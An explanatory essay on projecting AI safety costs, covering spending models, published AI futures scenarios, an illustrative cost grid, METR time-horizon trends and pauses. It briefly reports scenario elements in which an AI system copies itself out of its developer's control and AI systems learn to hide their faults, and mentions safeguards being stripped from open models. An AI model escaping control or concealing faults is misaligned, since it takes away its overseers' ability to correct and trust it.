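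Extinction also differs from many separate deaths because no one is left to have children. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people may accept risks to themselves that they would reject for humanity as a whole. They argue that this difference would act like a change in the discount rate, and they test rates from 0.2% to 5%. Over that range, the price for avoiding a 10% risk stays above 80% of consumption. But the discount rate is an imperfect substitute because it also changes the weight given to future growth.

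Philosophers who care about the long-term future object that the baseline ignores everyone not yet born. Jones leaves them out to show that selfish reasons might be enough to justify the spending. Including a future population as large as today's raises average spending in the simulations from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP. How many future people to count, and how much weight to give them, is an ethical choice outside the scope of the simulations.

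Others object that AI could also save lives, so delaying it could lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Jones found in earlier work that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. The spending model assumes that developers will build AI anyway, so it does not address whether to delay it. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could also increase other dangers, for example by designing deadly viruses, and that natural threats to humanity's survival are very small by comparison. Their reply addresses extinction but not ordinary deaths from disease.

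Another objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Published estimates of the chance that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity range from below 0.01% to above 95%. Jones responds by using wide ranges, but the choice of range affects the result. Raising the upper limit for the extinction risk from 2% to 10% increases average spending from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP.

There is even less evidence about how effective spending is. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, with no data favouring any part of that range. Experiments can measure the cost of correcting a known fault in a model, but researchers don't know how much each correction lowers the risk of extinction.

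## Projecting AI safety costs under different development paths

Projecting AI safety costs requires a development path and a cost structure. The path describes how fast AI systems become more capable, how many developers compete, and whether anyone pauses. The cost structure is the rule that turns a path into a cost, such as safety costs growing as a power of model size. Even a forecaster who correctly predicts that models will become 100 times as large needs a rule to estimate how much more safety work they will require.

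### Two sets of paths

In July 2025, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, published five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They arranged the scenarios by the speed of progress and by how concentrated development is, and described the positions as approximate. The web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, contains the same stories, which differ in who pays for safety and how much:

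- In Plateau, progress stalls and funding dries up. In one ending, a research group breaks the safeguards of a freely available model, and small firms have to buy protection against the cyberattacks that follow.
- In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents, and smaller models monitor these agents in real time. Monitoring is a running cost that grows with use as well as with model size.
- In Diplomacy, an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control. Governments then fund safety research together, and the European Commission pledges 35% of the computing capacity of its new public data centres.
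- In Arms race, the United States and China build secret military systems. They spend heavily on guarding data centres and neglect safety.
- In Take-off, AI systems automate AI research. Developers run only minimal checks because any delay could help a rival.

The number of developers matters most for research that everyone can share. If ten developers each pay for the same $1 billion research programme, they spend $10 billion. If they share the results, as companies do in Diplomacy, they could spend as little as $1 billion.

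On the Arms race and Take-off paths, developers spend little on safety because they skip the work. Keeping the risk at a fixed level would probably cost more on these paths than on the others, so low spending doesn't indicate a low cost. The calculations below estimate the cost of keeping the risk fixed.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) rates five other scenarios from 1 to 5 on six factors, three of which appear in the table. A high security score means that systems behave as intended and misuse causes less harm, regardless of how much it costs to achieve this. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than today's.

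| Scenario | Capability | Spread of development and access | Security | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | Investment cuts limit research, but defences mostly keep pace with attacks |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | Users can easily remove safeguards from freely available models |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | Dangerous incidents lead to better methods and shared standards |
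| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | Systems mostly do what operators intend, but serious misuse persists |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | An arms race pushes safety aside |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same capability score but very different security scores. A cost model whose only input is capability would give both the same safety cost, so it needs another input, such as the number of powerful models that anyone can modify. The scenarios also leave out action by the British government, so a forecaster would have to add the cost of new regulation separately.

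### A grid of paths and structures

An invented example shows how path and structure combine. Suppose safety takes 5% of a developer's budget today. The budget grows in proportion to scale, N, and the cost of keeping the risk fixed grows as N^a. If N becomes k times as large, safety's share of the budget becomes

5% × k^(a−1)

The table applies this formula to two paths and three structures. In the last column, each structure has a weight of one-third.

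| Growth in N | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 | Equally weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 0.5% | 5% | 12.6% | 6.0% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.05% | 5% | 31.5% | 12.2% |

A forecaster who publishes only the middle structure reports 5% on both paths, because the share in that structure is constant by definition. Readers would conclude that the path doesn't matter, although the mean share doubles from one path to the other.

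The result depends heavily on the weights, as the next table shows.

| Weights for a = 0.5, 1 and 1.2 | Mean share, 100-fold growth | Mean share, 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| One-third each | 6.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 9.1% | 20.4% |

The mean share is higher on the longer path in every row. It would be lower only if the weight on 1.2 were less than about one-fortieth of the weight on 0.5, because the share can fall by at most 5 percentage points but can rise by much more.

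The weights may also differ between paths. In one ending of Diplomacy, automated researchers find reliable ways to check new AI systems, which would favour a low exponent. In Take-off, AI systems learn to hide their faults, which would favour a high one. If the forecaster uses equal weights for 100-fold growth but the table's most optimistic weights for 10,000-fold growth, the mean share falls from 6.0% to 4.7% as N grows. With the most pessimistic weights for 10,000-fold growth instead, it rises to 20.4%.

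Several assumptions behind the grid are doubtful:

- The starting share of 5% is invented. Starting from 1% would divide every result by five. Starting from 20% would push the highest one to 126%, which means that developers could not meet the safety target within their budget and would have to slow down, accept more risk or find cheaper methods.
- The budget can't grow 10,000-fold in money. A $10 billion budget would become $100 trillion, close to the annual output of the world economy. The budget therefore has to mean an amount of computing, which gets cheaper over time.
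- The budget may not keep up with N. If it grows only as N^0.9, the middle structure no longer gives a constant 5%. Its share rises to 7.9% after 100-fold growth and 12.6% after 10,000-fold growth.
- The exponent may change with size, and the experiments described earlier hint that it rises. If it is 0.5 for the first hundredfold increase and 1 for the next, the share falls to 0.5% and stays there, ten times the 0.05% in the table.

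The growth factors are illustrative too. In Take-off, the computing used for training grows more than fivefold a year. At exactly fivefold, it would grow 100-fold in about three years and 10,000-fold in about six. The Centre for Future Generations also uses multiples of 100 and 10,000, but it counts them from GPT-4, released in 2023, not from today.

### Estimating how fast AI is moving

The grid takes the growth of N as given, but in practice forecasters have to estimate it, and their estimate depends on the model they choose. A common measure of progress is the "50% time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that this is not how long the system can work on its own, and that many people overstate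 how precise the figures are.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The table extends each trend for two years.

| Data used from | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
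| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |

Although all three rows assume exponential growth, the difference between them reflects more than uncertainty about one parameter. The choice of start year depends on a structural question, whether the trend really changed around 2024. Older data are misleading if it did, but the longer series is a better guide if the recent speed-up is temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* takes an intermediate position, arguing that progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing.

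The choice of tasks also affects the projection. In the January update, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the estimated post-2024 doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises projected growth over two years from about 100-fold to about 300-fold. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

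In March 2026, METR published a note on its statistical choices, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. METR had recently corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. Even if it lowered the newest models' horizons by the full 20% and left those of early 2024 models unchanged, the doubling time would rise only from 89 to about 93 days. The choice of start year affects the doubling time far more. According to a summary of the note, other reasonable statistical choices mostly give results within the existing wide margins of error, and the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

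The title *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a stronger claim. A participant in the discussion of that post wrote that estimates of the tasks AI systems can complete 80% of the time still depend mostly on prior assumptions, because the public data contain too little information about each task.

Later measurements have so far favoured the faster trend. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. From that point, the slow trend projects about 7 hours by early February 2026 and the fast trend about 9 hours. The Government Office for Science reports a measured horizon of 12 hours for that month. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reports that forecasts made only a month earlier were much too conservative. Still, one or two models above a trend line are weak evidence that the faster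 trend will last.

METR may not be able to settle the question with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could do almost all of the tasks. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

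A forecaster also can't simply use task length as N in the grid, because Canale measured most of the exponents against parameter count, and a different measure of capability would give different exponents. The budget is also unlikely to grow as fast as task length. If the safety burden grows in proportion to task length and the budget grows tenfold in two years, safety's share of the budget rises from 5% to about 7% on the slow trend and to about 150% on the fast trend. A share above 100% is impossible, so either the burden grows more slowly than task length, or developers on the fast trend can't keep the risk constant.

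### The neglect of structure in models of AI risk

Forecasts of harm from AI have a similar weakness. Some participants in online forums on AI risk argue that researchers keep refining the numbers in their models but rarely question the structure. The researchers use surveys, prediction markets and historical comparisons to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, then put the answers into much the same kind of model, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps that must all happen before a catastrophe. The best-known version, published by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in 2021, has six steps. Jones's simulations of safety spending have the same limitation, since all ten million use one risk function.

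A model's structure can determine its estimate of risk. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 70%, the risk is about 12%. If avoiding a catastrophe requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 70%, the risk is about 88%. Better estimates of the probabilities would not show which structure is correct.

Multiplying steps also leaves out timing. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody finds a reliable safety method first. The best guess is that the catastrophe would come in 2055 and the method in 2060. A model that uses only these dates gives a risk of 10%, because the method comes too late. If each date instead follows an independent normal distribution centered on its best guess, with a standard deviation of ten years, the method has a 36% chance of coming first, which lowers the risk to 6.4%.

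Projected costs also depend on when a lasting solution arrives. A forecaster who assumes it will arrive only after the projection ends will include research costs for every year, even if there is a good chance of finding one earlier.

The model with timing isn't necessarily better, because it treats safety as one problem with one solution, while developers may have to solve a series of problems. It also assumes that a solution takes a certain amount of time, though the real constraint may be money or skilled researchers. Recent work pays more attention to structure than the forum critics found. Gan, for example, tested 13 versions of how safety research might work. But forecasters have no record of AI catastrophes to test these structures against, and only small experiments on what safety costs.

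### How developers' choices affect the cost

The cost of AI safety depends on the development path, but it can also change that path, because developers who find safety work expensive may slow down, skip some of it or look for cheaper methods.

Canale explores one such feedback in a toy model with invented numbers. Each correction to an AI system permanently uses up part of its capacity, and the developer makes room by building a larger system. Suppose the corrections for each generation take up 5% of its capacity. If every generation is twice as large as the last, the accumulated corrections settle at 5% of the next generation's capacity. If each is 25% larger, they settle at 20%, and if each is 5% larger, they eventually use up all of it.

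In this model, a developer that slows down has less capacity for its past corrections. If the burden grows faster than N, the developer has to grow faster and faster to keep the same share of capacity free, and that growth creates more faults to correct.

A developer might not foresee this problem. In one version of the toy model, a power law fitted to the sizes observed so far has an exponent of 0.91, which suggests that safety's share will fall. But the fastest-growing risk that the developer corrects has an exponent of 1.15, and the corrections eventually use up all the spare capacity. Canale chose these numbers for illustration and acknowledges that corrections in real systems do not lock away parts of the model. If developers can carry corrections over to new systems cheaply, slower growth would not necessarily make safety more expensive.

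Research can weaken the feedback by changing the cost structure. Canale points out that each exponent is specific to a combination of risk, correction method and test, so a better method can lower it. In the grid, lowering the exponent from 1.2 to 1.1 cuts the share after 10,000-fold growth from 31.5% to 12.6%. Developers on a fast path gain more from such research but have less time to do it.

Competition reduces spending on safety. In Take-off, the leading company keeps its latest model for internal use and skips time-consuming safeguards. A forecaster who assumes the company will pay for whatever safety requires would overestimate its spending and underestimate the risk.

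### Pauses as a cost

A pause in development delays safety costs but doesn't reduce them unless developers use the time to find cheaper methods. Suppose N grows tenfold a year for four years, a total of 10,000-fold. With an exponent of 1.2, safety takes 31.5% of the budget in the fourth year. If developers pause for one of those years, N grows only 1,000-fold and the share is 19.9%, but it reaches 31.5% a year later. Comparing costs only by year would make this delay look like a saving, so a projection should also give costs by level of capability.

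A pause, such as Anthropic's delay in training a new model over security concerns, also costs money. At the company's rate of spending on computing in the first half of 2026, leaving a tenth of its capacity idle would have cost about $150 million a month. That is more than twice what the company seems to have spent on computing for safety, roughly $65 million a month. A projection that includes only safety research could therefore leave out the largest cost.

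How much a developer loses depends on what it pauses. If it stops training new models, it may be able to use the computing capacity to serve customers. If it delays a release, it loses sales but can use the new model for its own research. If it stops running its most capable models, it cannot use them for either purpose.

Whether a pause pays for itself depends on the cost structure. Suppose a pause costs 30% of one year's budget and lets developers find a method that halves the safety burden after 10,000-fold growth. The table shows how long it takes to recover the cost if the annual budget then stays constant.

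| Exponent | Safety share without the pause | Annual saving, share of budget | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.025% | 1,200 years |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 12 years |
| 1.2 | 31.5% | 15.8% | about 2 years |

These figures leave out the harm a pause might prevent, and preventing that harm could justify a pause even with the lowest exponent. They also assume the pause leads to better methods, which it might not. In one ending of *Diplomacy*, the United States and China stop their companies from releasing more capable models but allow internal development to continue. Outside safety researchers then can't study the newest systems, and safety work falls further behind.

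### Whether to give paths probabilities

Neither set of scenarios comes with probabilities. Özcan and colleagues say they aren't predicting a single outcome, and the Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its report. It also says that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will combine elements of several. Probabilities for these scenarios would therefore have no clear meaning, even if they added up to 100%.

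Giving each scenario a fifth of the probability would also be hard to defend because of how the scenarios were chosen. For its first set, written in 2023, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, removed the implausible ones, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. Scenarios chosen for variety are useful for testing a plan. But as with collections of climate scenarios, the share that describes a given kind of future reflects how the scenarios were selected, not how likely that future is.

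If a budget holder still needs an expected cost, the forecaster can define paths that don't overlap, for example by whether N grows more or less than 1,000-fold in ten years, and ask experts how likely each is. If the forecaster gives no probabilities, readers will probably supply their own, as they do with models published without weights.

Probabilities are least useful for events that the reader controls. A government deciding whether to require a pause needs to know the cost with a pause and the cost without one. An average of the two, weighted by the chance that the government will act, would not help it decide. Another country's government, which doesn't control that decision, could reasonably assign the same pause a probability.

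With equal weights on the grid's two paths and on its three structures, the mean share is 9.1%. Differences between the structures account for about 74% of the variance, and differences between the paths for only 8%. The remaining 17% or so arises because switching from one path to the other lowers the share when the exponent is 0.5 but raises it when the exponent is 1.2. Knowing the path alone would therefore remove little of the uncertainty, but the path would matter a great deal if the exponent were known to be 1.2.

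The clearest way to report such a projection is to publish the whole grid, with weights for the structures and a separate mean for each path. Readers can then work out how likely a path must be to change a decision. With equal weights for the structures, a developer that sets aside 10% of its budget for safety can cover the expected share as long as the probability of 10,000-fold growth is below about 64%. A developer that can't defend any probability can use a rule such as minimax regret instead.
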